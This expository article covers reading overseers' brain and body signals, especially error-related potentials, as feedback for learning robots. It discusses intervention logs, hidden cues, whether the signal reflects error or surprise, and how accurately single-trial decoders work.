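# Brain and body signals as records of an overseer's reaction to a learning agent

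## What an intervention log leaves out, and what a body signal could add

An overseer is a person who watches an agent, such as a robot or a learning program, and can stop or correct it. When the agent does something wrong, the overseer's brain and body often react before the hand moves, and sometimes the hand never moves. Electrodes on the scalp pick up one such reaction, the error-related potential (ErrP), which occurs after a person perceives an error. Other sensors pick up changes in skin conductance, pulse, pupil size and blood oxygen. A reaction record is a time-stamped recording of such activity from which researchers infer that the overseer reacted. Neuroscientists described the ErrP in the early 1990s, and engineers have since used it to correct cursors and spelling programs and to train robots. The work is still small in scale. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot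 collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) found thirteen articles that used the signal in human-robot collaboration, all from laboratories.

Suppose a supervisor is watching a robot arm learn to move parts from a tray to a bin. The arm has a camera but no microphone. A colleague shouts outside the camera's view, and the supervisor takes the shout for a warning. She presses stop at 14.2 seconds, although the arm is doing nothing wrong. A blue crate happens to be at the edge of the picture at that moment.

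The log of this episode records a time (14.2 seconds) and a state (the joint angles, gripper position and camera image). It does not record when she first reacted, which was before the press, nor does it record the shout or why she acted on it.

"State" is a term from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) gives the standard account. At each step the agent receives information about its situation (the state), does something (the action), and receives a number that grades the result (the reward). A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. A good reward function is hard to write down, which is one reason to have a person give the grades.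 Imitation learning, a related method, fits the policy to what an expert did, and it can use an overseer's takeovers as data.

### From the press to the cause

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) starts with a typical log, which records the state, the action and whether the expert intervened at each step. It adds an estimate of how much error the expert was tolerating at the time. The paper builds on an earlier method that treats the states just before a takeover as bad and trains the policy to avoid them. That is reasonable if people step in at once, but often they do not. While collecting data, the researchers saw some experts fail to react in time and others notice a mistake but wait to see whether the agent would recover. If a driver takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car's policy can learn to avoid trees without learning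 to stay on the road.

Their model of the overseer makes the difficulty exact. A takeover occurs at step *t* when

Σ c\*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed over the steps from *t − w* to *t*.

Here c\* is the cost the overseer privately assigns to a state and an action, *w* is the number of past steps that count, and α is the overseer's tolerance. A distracted or trusting person has a high α and intervenes late. With *w* = 30, a takeover at step 35 may be due to anything from step 5 onwards. Zhu and colleagues narrow this down by asking the expert afterwards how late the intervention was.

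In the stop-button case, their remedy would help with the timing but not with the cause. The cost in the formula depends only on states and actions, so it can't include a shout. A learner would have to assign any cost it infers from the supervisor's press to the arm's movements or to something in the picture, possibly the crate.

Intervention logs are still useful. In an experiment for *Q-OIL* (2026), a method for learning from interventions, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. The robot made less progress just before takeovers than at other times, so a stall is a reasonable guess at why people step in, though only for the average takeover. The corrections were also noisy. By the experimenters' reference measure, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases.

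The time of the press also carries some information, but identical time stamps can reflect quite different judgements, depending on who is pressing. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that the timing of a physical correction helped to infer a person's goal before the correction was complete, but added little about the simple task's objectives. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), the experimenters fixed a failure point in each of four scenarios and measured when people intervened relative to it. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, and the experimenters had to ask them all why. Novices named plain cues such as stalling or a nearby wall, while the more experienced operators gave the robot time to recover on its own.

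One response is to keep a fuller log. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists what an intervention record should preserve: which stretches the robot controlled and which the human did, what the policy proposed and what the robot executed, the outcome, and what triggered the takeover. A computer can fill in most of these fields by itself, but in the stop-button case only the supervisor knows the trigger.

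### Hidden cues and innocent features

The shout is a hidden cue, meaning information that made the overseer react but that the agent does not observe. A learner can go wrong even when no cue is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models trained on the same human driving. One sees the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. The other model, with the dashboard masked, must rely on what it sees on the road, including pedestrians, and drives well.

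Testing on more of the same data does not expose the mistake. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results for models that learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with or without access to a record of the car's recent path. The model with the record predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but when it drove the simulated car, it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A learner that had linked the supervisor's press to the blue crate could likewise score well on other sessions from the same room, as long as the crate stayed where it was.

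In the dashboard light example, the true cause was visible to the learner. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) covers the case where it is not. Its example, which is close to the robot arm's, is a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone and learns from a driver who responds to horns. Let F, B and S be the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 at random, and let the horn sound when an odd number of them equal 1. The driver acts on the horn and always earns the full reward of 1. A car with cameras on all sides can work out from F, B and S whether the horn is sounding, so it matches the driver without hearing anything. Without the side camera, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever policy it follows. A hidden cue is therefore harmless when the remaining sensors allow the learner to reconstruct it. In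 the robot arm example, the missing microphone might not have mattered if the camera had shown the colleague waving.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, have since given the distinction a general form. They write the recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^ε,

where π_E is the expert's policy, u^o is what the expert observes and the learner does not (the hidden cue), and u^ε is noise that neither of them observes. The best a learner can do is to average the expert's policy over the hidden cues that its own history makes likely. If nothing in the camera's history goes along with shouting, that average amounts to a small, even tendency to stop anywhere, and the crate plays no part in it. But this is the result for unlimited data. After one stop, or ten, the crate can look like an excellent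 predictor.

### Reactions nobody asked for

Stop-button presses, ratings and demonstrations are explicit feedback because the person means to tell the agent something. Implicit feedback consists of reactions that people have anyway. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used facial expressions and head movements. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi collect passengers and hit obstacles, and their pay depended on its earnings. The experimenters told them that their reactions were being recorded for research and did not ask them to teach. Six co-authors then watched the recordings, with the meaning of the objects hidden, and tried to rank three types of object by reward. Five did better than chance on average, but only one person's result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reactions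 therefore carried information about reward, but most of the observers could not reliably interpret it.

Brain signals have an advantage over facial expressions, which people can suppress. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) recommends ErrPs as a substitute for reward because they arise involuntarily and do not interrupt the task. The overseer still has to pay attention. An older review, *Errare machinale est* (2014), cites evidence that the response varies with how engaged a person is, and that it tends to be smaller in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it, which is a drawback when the overseer only watches the agent.

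Cui and colleagues also explain why implicit feedback is hard to interpret. A reaction may anticipate an event or follow it after a variable delay, the person may be reacting to something other than the agent, and a smile can express satisfaction or frustration. Much the same doubts apply to a signal from the brain or the skin, and they raise four questions: when the overseer reacted, what the reaction was to, why the overseer reacted, and how often the reading is wrong. A signal can help answer one of these questions without helping with the others. For example, a brain recording on the same clock as the robot's log might correct the time by showing that the supervisor reacted well before 14.2 seconds, but it would not contain the shout.

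### Averages and single epochs

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. It follows those changes within milliseconds, but each electrode picks up a mixture of all the brain activity beneath it, along with eye blinks, muscle tension and electrical interference. The response to any one event is small by comparison. In an example from Zhang and Luck (2023), a response to faces might measure 4 microvolts against a background of 40 microvolts.

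Researchers therefore repeat the event many times. They cut out an epoch, about one second of recording, around each occurrence, then line the epochs up on the event and average them point by point. The recording in epoch *k* is x_k(t) = s(t) + n_k(t), where s is the response and n_k the background. Averaging *N* epochs leaves s unchanged and divides the typical size of the background by √N. If the background starts at 40 microvolts, averaging 100 epochs reduces it to 4, level with the response, and averaging 1,600 reduces it to 1. The calculation assumes, as *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* states, that the response is consistent from trial to trial and that the background is random.

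Researchers have studied such averaged responses for more than 80 years, according to *Brain responses vary in duration*, while single-trial analysis has mainly been used in brain-computer interfaces. A learning agent also needs single-trial analysis. The arm makes a given movement once, perhaps from a state it will never visit again, so the overseer's reaction can't be repeated and averaged. The grade is also most useful before the next update.

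A decoder is a trained classifier that turns a single epoch into a probability that the person perceived an error. In several of the experiments that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues reviewed, the agent received a reward of −1 when the decoder reported an error and +1 when it did not, so every misreading gave the agent the wrong reward. Misreadings are common. In *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the weak signal and to the variation of the response from one trial to the next. Their tutorial covers filters that combine electrodes and moments in time, which recover some of what averaging would have supplied. Cutting out an epoch also requires a known event time. In most experiments the computer that stages the error supplies one, but in the stop-button case nobody logged the time of the shout.

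### How to count misreadings

Suppose an overseer watches 100 movements, of which 20 are errors, a base rate of 20 percent. A decoder flags 14 of the 20 errors, a true positive rate of 70 percent, and leaves 72 of the 80 correct movements unflagged, a true negative rate of 90 percent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, here 80 percent. Plain accuracy, the share of all movements classified correctly, is 86 percent. That figure overstates how well the decoder works, because a decoder that never flagged anything would have a plain accuracy of 80 percent. Its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as a coin toss.

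Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate. The trustworthiness of a flag does, and heavily. With the same two rates, 1,000 movements give the following:

| Base rate of errors | Errors flagged | Correct movements flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% |

In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the experimenters programmed the robot to err in 20 to 35 percent of trials, and average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2 percent. A robot arm makes fewer errors as its training succeeds, so unless the decoder also improves, a growing share of the decoder's error flags will be false alarms.

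## What an error-related potential is, and whether it signals error or surprise

A decoder labels an epoch as an error when it resembles the epochs that followed errors in its training data. In most experiments, errors are also rare and unexpected, so the brain could be responding to the error or to the surprise. To separate these possibilities, it helps to know the components of the averaged response, which are peaks or dips with a typical time and place on the scalp. The term "ErrP" covers several of these components, and engineers use it more than neuroscientists do.

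### The components

The best known component is the error-related negativity (ERN), a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp just after a person makes a mistake. Researchers using implanted electrodes had reported signs of error processing in the 1960s, and groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring independently found the ERN with EEG around 1990. Their participants had to choose quickly between responses and sometimes chose wrongly. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) reports that the dip begins as the muscles of the responding hand become active and peaks about 80 milliseconds (ms) later. It is larger when participants are paid to favour accuracy over speed. Among errors, it is largest when people get both the hand and the finger wrong.

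A slower rise, the error positivity (Pe), usually follows at 200 to 500 ms, further back on the head, and accompanies awareness of the mistake. *Are errors detected before they occur?* treats the Pe as the mark of conscious detection, citing experiments in which people noticed their errors and produced a Pe although the ERN was weak or absent.

The brain also responds when people learn they have made an error. In a 1997 experiment, participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, then received a signal showing whether they had been close enough. About 250 ms after a signal that they had not, the voltage dipped over much the same part of the scalp as in the ERN. This dip is called the feedback-related negativity (FRN), and it occurs whether the feedback is seen, heard or felt. Holroyd and Coles point out that the button press was over by then, so whatever causes the FRN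 cannot be part of making the error.

Two further components, the N2 and the P3, can occur without an error. The N2 is a dip at 200 to 300 ms that is common when a stimulus conflicts with what came before. The P3, or P300, is a rise from about 300 ms that follows rare, task-relevant stimuli, such as an occasional high tone in a series of low ones. Both appear in ErrP experiments. When a robot turned its head in a different direction from the one a person had indicated, the response consisted of an N2 at 200 ms and a P3 at 300 ms.

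The ERN, FRN and N2 probably share a source, the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Errare machinale est* describes the same sequence of voltage changes across the scalp whatever caused the error: a dip at the front and centre, a rise in the same place, then a rise further back. It is unclear whether the same process produces this sequence each time.

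### What subtraction leaves behind

Engineers usually report the ErrP as a difference wave, which is the average over error trials minus the average over correct trials. The subtraction removes any response common to both, such as the response to seeing something move. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues warn that what remains may not all concern errors. They suspect that engineers use the method anyway because a decoder needs only a difference between the two kinds of trial, whatever its origin.

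A small formula shows what can be left over. Let v be the response to seeing the movement, e the response to an error as such, r the extra response to a rare event, and g the response to a success. If errors are rare and the responses simply add up, then

difference = (v + e + r) − (v + g) = e + r − g.

Errors are rare in most experiments, so the rarity term r is present. In the training phase of *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, for example, people watched a simulated robot that made the wrong movement 11 percent of the time. A decoder trained on such data could do well by detecting rare events rather than errors.

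The success term g matters too. In *A Single-Trial Estimation of the Feedback-Related Negativity*, Becker, Nitsch and colleagues (2014) repeated the one-second task while recording EEG and brain blood flow together. The difficulty adjusted so that good, bad and uninformative feedback each made up about a third of trials, so rarity could not explain differences between them. In the 15 people with usable data, the voltage was lower after bad news than after good news, as expected. But the voltage tracked activity in the brain's reward regions from trial to trial only after good news, with more activity when the voltage was more positive. This suggests that at least part of the "negativity" after bad news is the absence of the response that good news produces.

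Eye movements can also contribute to the measured difference between errors and correct moves. If a cursor's errors always go left and its correct moves always go right, the eyes follow the cursor, and the voltage they generate differs between the two conditions. Experimenters can prevent this by balancing the directions across the two conditions, and *Errare machinale est* reports that eye movements have had little influence on the signals used for decoding.

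### Seven kinds of error

The brain-machine interface literature distinguishes seven types of ErrP by what goes wrong. For each type, the table gives the peaks from one set of experiments, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list them. Times run from the event, such as the keypress, the feedback or the collision.

| Type | What goes wrong | Reported peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The person presses the wrong key | Negative 80 ms, positive 200–500 ms |
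| Feedback | A signal tells the person that their choice was wrong | Negative 230–330 ms |
| Target | The target jumps while the person is reaching for it | Positive 341 ms |
| Interaction | The machine does something other than what the person commanded | Positive 200 ms, negative 250 ms, positive 320 ms, negative 450 ms |
| Execution | A movement that the person is steering goes off course | Positive 229 ms, negative 287 ms, positive 367 ms, negative 461 ms |
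| Outcome | The movement misses its goal, as when a cursor hits an obstacle | Negative 2 ms, positive 268 ms, negative 486 ms, positive 742 ms |
| Observation | An agent that the person does not control makes a mistake | Positive 200 ms, negative 260 ms, positive 330 ms |

The boundaries between these error types are loose. In experiments on both interaction errors and execution errors, the system carries out something other than the command, and the waveforms look similar. No type has a fixed waveform, either. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to specify which components each type should show but could not, because the peaks and their timing varied from study to study even when the tasks were similar. In studies of observation errors, for example, people watching a cursor produced the three peaks in the table, while people watching simulated or real robots produced only a positive peak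 at 300 ms and a negative one at 400 ms.

*Errare machinale est* describes a comparison in which six people monitored a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The peaks of the error-related potential came at different times in the three tasks, but their size and the overall shape of the wave did not differ significantly.

The types describe what the experimenter arranged, and one overseer could produce several of them. If the supervisor in the stop-button case steers the arm and it goes the wrong way, that is an interaction error. If she then hits stop by accident, that is a response error, which the robot did not cause. It is hard to tell from a single brain response which type of error occurred.

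### Watching someone else's mistake

An overseer mostly watches, so observation errors matter most here. The classic demonstration, in Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues' account, is an experiment by van Schie and colleagues (2004). Participants first moved a joystick in the direction of an arrowhead while ignoring the arrowheads on either side of it. Then they sat opposite an experimenter who did the same task, and counted the experimenter's errors. The participants' display now showed only the central arrowhead, which made the errors easy to spot.

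In the 16 people with usable data, the response to their own errors peaked 80 ms after the joystick moved. When the experimenter erred, a similar dip began 90 ms after the movement and peaked at 252 ms. Some delay makes sense, since an observer has to see the movement first. The scalp patterns were also similar. A single source in the medial frontal cortex, fitted to people's own errors, explained 92.4 percent of the variance in the pattern for observed errors.

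The recordings also showed that the observer's motor cortex began to prepare the correct response before the experimenter responded. This preparation kept building if the experimenter chose correctly and quickly fell away if not. An observer therefore compares what happens with a prediction, and the brain signal records a mismatch. The activity did not reach the hands, whose muscles stayed quiet during observation in five additional participants.

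People show similar brain responses when they watch machines make errors. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a 2017 review, reports that most studies of people monitoring an automated system found an observational negativity, a later positivity or both. Another common sign of error processing is theta activity (rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second) over the middle of the frontal lobes. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people supervised a simulated collision-avoidance system. The system's errors produced more theta activity than its correct responses did, between 160 and 450 ms after it responded.

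In van Schie's experiment, the experimenter erred on only about 9 percent of trials, so the observers could have been responding to the error, to its rarity or to both.

### Worse than expected, or merely unexpected

Holroyd and Coles proposed that the ERN is a teaching signal of the kind used in reinforcement learning. They started from recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys that learned to press a lever for a reward when a light came on. At first the cells fired when the reward arrived. Once a monkey knew the task, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward then failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. The cells seem to track how far events depart from a prediction, since a signal of pleasure would have continued to follow the reward.

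Reinforcement learning programs calculate a similar quantity, the temporal difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the reward the learner expected from its previous situation, r is the reward it just received, and V(s′) is the reward it expects from its current situation, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A negative δ means the outcome was worse than expected. In Holroyd and Coles's theory, a negative δ takes the form of a brief drop in dopamine. The drop releases cells in the anterior cingulate cortex from inhibition, which produces the ERN, and the cortex uses the signal to learn which of the brain's competing systems should control movement. The theory also covers the FRN, which occurs when feedback is the first sign that the outcome is worse than expected.

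The theory appeals to people who want to train robots on brain signals because the overseer's brain would already be doing part of the calculation. But δ is relative to what the overseer expects, so it does not by itself rate the robot's action.

The rival view is that the response marks surprise, whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, describe one version, the predicted response-outcome (PRO) model, in which the anterior cingulate cortex responds to any violation of expectancy. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* describes the choice as one between a signed prediction error, which falls as outcomes get worse, and an unsigned one, which grows with any departure from expectation. Linking the signal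 to dopamine does not show which error it reflects, because researchers have found some dopamine cells that respond to signed errors and others that respond to unsigned ones.

The accounts differ in how the brain's response should depend on the failure rate. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and p is the share of failures, an overseer who has learned this rate expects a score of 1 − p. A failure then falls short of expectation by 1 − p, and a success exceeds it by p. If the brain responds to failure regardless of expectation, the difference between its responses on error and correct trials is the same at every p. If it responds only to outcomes that are worse than expected, the difference is 1 − p. If it responds to surprise in either direction, the difference is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p.

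| Share of failures | Failure as such | Worse than expected | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

At the error rates that most experiments use, all three columns are positive, so finding an ErrP does not favour any of the three accounts. The predictions differ in more than size only when failures are about as common as successes, or more common. On the surprise account, the difference between the responses to failures and successes disappears when the error rate is 50 percent, and above that rate successes produce the larger response.

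### A part that belongs to the hand

In *Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) studied people's own errors by measuring when they released a key as well as when they pressed it. Thirty people sorted letters by pressing a left or a right key against a deadline. They held wrong presses for 120 ms on average and correct ones for 142 ms, as if they had begun to cancel the wrong presses.

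When each person's errors were split in half by how long the key was held, the shorter presses came with a much larger ERN (−4.18 microvolts against −1.16) that peaked sooner (52 ms against 75). A further analysis separated activity tied to the press from activity tied to the release, and errors produced a dip at both. The reinforcement learning theory can explain the dip at the press, but it has trouble explaining the one at the release, because letting go of a key gives no new information about the outcome. Pfister and colleagues also simulated another well-known theory, in which the ERN reflects conflict between two responses that are active at once. The simulation reproduced only the dip at the press. They conclude that part of the ERN reflects the cancelling of the wrong movement.

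An overseer who only watches has no keypress to cancel, and the hand muscles of van Schie's observers showed no activity. So this part of the ERN should be missing from the response to observed errors, which may be one reason that response is smaller. Findings about people's own slips therefore don't automatically apply to people watching a robot.

### An expected failure

A supervisor may know that the robot arm, early in its training, drops most of the parts it picks up. If the brain responds to failure itself, its response to another drop should be as large as if drops were rare. The response should be small but still present under the reinforcement learning theory, and no larger than the response to a success under the surprise account.

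Chavarriaga and Millán (2010) had six people watch a cursor move in steps towards or away from a target, with errors on 20 or 40 percent of moves. Ferrez and Millán had earlier tested error rates of up to 50 percent with a cursor that people controlled themselves. According to *Errare machinale est*, the ErrPs at the higher rates were similar in form but smaller. The 50 percent result is more informative because a pure surprise signal should have disappeared at that rate. A response that is smaller but still present matches the prediction in the "worse than expected" column, although a mixture of error and surprise would look much the same.

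Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018), in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*, made errors more common than successes. Participants in a virtual reality room saw a life-size arm, placed as if it were their own, reach for a glass and miss on 70 of 100 trials. Successful and missed reaches were the same for the first 700 ms and differed only in the last 300 ms. The researchers did not tell participants how often to expect a miss.

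Pezzetta's doctoral thesis reports the study's results for the 23 people analysed. Just after the movement ended, the voltage at the front and centre of the scalp was lower for misses than for successful grasps (1.76 against 3.54 microvolts), and theta activity was higher. The surprise account predicts the opposite. Rarity did affect other parts of the recording. The later positivity was about the same for common misses and rare successes (5.48 and 5.22 microvolts), possibly because both errors and rare events increase it. Alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles per second), which tends to drop when something catches a person's attention, dropped more for the rare successes.

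There are two reasons for caution. First, Pezzetta notes that some earlier observation experiments with equal numbers of errors and correct actions found no negativity, as the surprise account predicts, and that others had conflicting results. Second, the participants had a lifetime of seeing hands reach glasses. If twenty minutes of misses did not undo that expectation, each miss was still a surprise. Pezzetta and colleagues similarly suggest that the brain compares the movement with how a learned action ought to go. A supervisor has no lifelong expectation about an unfamiliar robot, so her response to its failures might fade sooner.

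*Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment closest to an overseer's position. Nineteen people watched four computer algorithms do the arrowhead task. Two of the algorithms were right 90 percent of the time and two 60 percent. A cover story credited one algorithm at each accuracy level to top programmers and the other to poor ones. The story affected people's trust at first, but after one round of watching, their trust ratings followed the algorithms' actual performance.

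The algorithm's errors produced an early negativity that did not change significantly with its reliability or reputation. The later positivity averaged 6.29 microvolts for errors by the reliable algorithms and 3.61 for errors by the unreliable ones. For correct answers, it rose from 0.20 microvolts with the reliable algorithms to 1.23 with the unreliable ones. The gap between errors and correct answers therefore shrank from about 6.1 to 2.4 microvolts, a steeper fall than the one in the "worse than expected" column between 10 and 40 percent. This steeper fall and the rise for correct answers make the later positivity look like a response to surprise. It was also larger when people trusted the algorithm more.

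The early negativity looks more like a response to error, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from not finding an effect. De Visser and colleagues suggest that the component may have been too small relative to the background for a change to show.

A decoder that relies on the later positivity will receive a weaker signal as the overseer gets used to the robot's failures, even though the failures are just as bad. If a learning robot keeps making the same mistake, its reward could improve only because the overseer is no longer surprised.

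### A rare but welcome move

The same clumsy arm might instead place a part perfectly, by a route the supervisor has never seen it take. The reinforcement learning theory then predicts no negativity, or a positive shift, while the surprise account predicts a large negativity, much like the one for an unexpected failure.

Many studies find a larger FRN for unexpected losses, as the reinforcement learning theory predicts. Bellebaum and Daum (2008), for instance, found it larger for bad outcomes that were less likely. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning*, a 2012 review, explains why most such results are inconclusive. They come from difference waves, which subtract the response to gains from the response to losses. If unexpected gains also produced a smaller negativity, the subtraction would still give the result the theory predicts.

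Experiments that look at good outcomes separately give the theory less support. The same review describes work by Oliveira and colleagues in which good and bad feedback produced an equally large FRN when it contradicted people's expectations. *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates* reports mixed results. The difference between responses to rewards and missed rewards was most reliable when people expected something good, which fits the theory. But unexpected good outcomes produced more negative responses than expected ones, which fits the PRO model.

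Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found that the FRN was more negative when a reward failed to come than when it came. It was also more negative when a loss failed to come than when it came, even though avoiding a loss is a good outcome. This pattern fits neither the view that the FRN signals error nor the view that it signals surprise. Huang and Yu suggest that it signals getting less of something than expected, whether or not the person wanted it.

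Error and surprise may both contribute. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the word "wrong" produced a larger FRN than "correct", and unexpected feedback produced a larger FRN than expected feedback. Being wrong had the stronger effect, accounting for 58 percent of the relevant variance, compared with 27 percent for expectation.

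These experiments used rewards, losses and verdicts, none of which an overseer receives while watching a robot. The virtual-arm experiment is closer to the overseer's situation, and its rare successes did not produce the larger negativity that the surprise account predicts. But it compared rare successes with common failures. Testing whether rarity itself adds negativity would require showing the same people both rare and common successes.

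The early negativity is therefore probably sensitive to both error and surprise, in proportions that depend on the task, and the later positivity is more sensitive to surprise. A decoder learns whatever mixture of the two its training data contain. Data from a robot that errs 11 percent of the time include rare failures and common successes but no rare successes, so a decoder trained on them has no basis for classifying the arm's new route correctly. If it classifies the route as an error and the program turns that into a reward of −1, the arm will learn to avoid the best move it has made.

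## How reliably a single reaction can be read

A decoder must find the response in one noisy epoch, whether it has learned to recognise errors, surprise or both. It will sometimes miss a real reaction and sometimes report one that did not occur. How often it makes either mistake depends on the processing, the person and the design of the experiment.

### From electrodes to a probability

Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, built a decoder that ran live while 15 people steered a robot arm towards one of two targets. Participants moved a hand across a table, hidden from their view, and the robot copied the movement. In 30 percent of trials, the robot stopped partway and lifted its hand 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an error-related potential, the participant regained control.

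The equipment recorded from 61 electrodes on the scalp and three near the eyes, 500 times a second. Before the experiment, participants moved their eyes and blinked on purpose, and the program used that recording to estimate how eye activity appears at each scalp electrode and subtract it. A filter then kept only rhythms of 1 to 10 cycles per second, the range of the slow waves that make up the ErrP. This also removes much of the electrical activity of the face and neck muscles, which is mostly faster. A live filter can use only samples that have already arrived, which delays and distorts the wave. In the training data, the main positive peak came 354 ms after the error and the main negative peak 568 ms after it.

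Researchers who analyse a recording afterwards can clean it more thoroughly. A common method, independent component analysis, splits the recording into components that vary independently, and researchers discard those that look like eye or muscle activity. John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, recorded from 32 electrodes and discarded every component that a labelling program rated as less than 30 percent brain activity. On average, only five components per person remained.

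The next step is to cut epochs from the recording and turn them into features, the numbers that the classifier receives. Lopes-Dias and colleagues used the stretch from 300 to 750 ms after the error. Correct trials contain no error, so for those they counted from an arbitrary moment one second after the start of the trial. Each epoch contained about 13,700 voltages (61 electrodes at 225 moments), but each participant supplied only 240 training trials, 72 of them with errors. Principal component analysis, which describes data by the patterns that account for most of the variation, reduced the 13,700 numbers to about 140.

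A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With features x, weights w and a constant b, the probability that the epoch followed an error is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Lopes-Dias and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which calculates the weights as

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_error − μ_correct).

Here μ_error and μ_correct are the average features of the two kinds of epoch, and Σ describes how the features vary together. A feature gets a large weight if it differs between error and correct trials and is otherwise steady. With 140 features, Σ has almost 10,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 240 trials. A correction called shrinkage therefore pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix in which the features vary independently.

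*EEGNet* (2016) introduced a small neural network that learns its own features. One layer learns temporal filters, the next learns how to combine the electrodes, and a third summarises how the filtered signal develops during the epoch. A final layer gives the probabilities of "error" and "correct". The paper tested the network on four kinds of brain signal, including the ERN. The network is still commonly used. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, for example, trained it on two-second epochs from 12 people who had watched a real robot make errors.

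### Searching without a time stamp

Sliding-window detection does not need a known event time. The program examines a window of the recording, moves the window forward slightly and examines it again. In the robot-arm experiment, the window was 450 ms long and moved 18 ms at a time, which gives about 55 readings a second. With so many readings, some will be high by chance. The program therefore raised an alarm only when two consecutive windows exceeded a threshold τ:

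p_k > τ and p_(k+1) > τ.

A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more reactions. For each person, the researchers tried 41 thresholds on the training data and kept the one with the highest product of the true positive and true negative rates.

In the live test, the decoder detected 70.0 percent of errors and left 86.8 percent of correct trials unflagged. These figures count whole trials, so a correct trial passed only if no alarm occurred at any point during it. Correct trials lasted two seconds on average, so false alarms in 13.2 percent of them amount to about four a minute, or 250 an hour.

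An error trial counted as a success if no alarm came before the error and at least one came after it. This rule is generous because the robot stood still after an undetected error for the rest of the six-second trial, and a chance alarm during that wait counted as a detection. But every participant's detections clustered within a second of the error, so chance alarms probably account for little of the 70 percent.

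*Feel Your Reach* (Müller-Putz, Kobler and colleagues, 2022) reports that a decoder was less accurate when it didn't know when an error had occurred. The data came from an earlier experiment by the same group, in which 15 people steered a cursor with a joystick. When the decoder knew the time of the error, it detected 81.8 percent of errors and raised a false alarm in 3.6 percent of correct trials. When it had to search the whole trial, it detected 64.5 percent of errors and raised a false alarm in 16 percent of correct trials.

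Knowing roughly when to look may recover some of this loss. Kim, Maurus and colleagues, in *Asynchronous classification of error-related potentials in human-robot interaction*, had nine people watch a simulated robot that announced which tool it would point to and sometimes pointed to a different one. Balanced accuracy averaged 91 percent, but the researchers scored only windows that ended in a two-second period of each 15-second episode, when the arm's direction was already clear. They chose that period because they knew how the robot would move. In the stop-button case, nobody could have known in advance to look for a reaction just after the shout.

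### Accuracy and the experiments behind it

The laboratory studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, most of them with staged errors, had average accuracies of 54 to 87.2 percent. The lowest figure comes from a study of only two people, who supervised a robot as it chose where to drill. The robot still reached the right target 97.3 percent of the time because the supervisors could also correct it with hand gestures, which the system read from their muscles. The highest figure comes from a study in which a robot learned what a person's gestures meant. Accuracy was about 81.8 percent in a game of guessing a robot's choice from its gaze, 78.6 percent with a simulated wheelchair that approached obstacles, and about 60 percent with a robot arm that moved along a grid.

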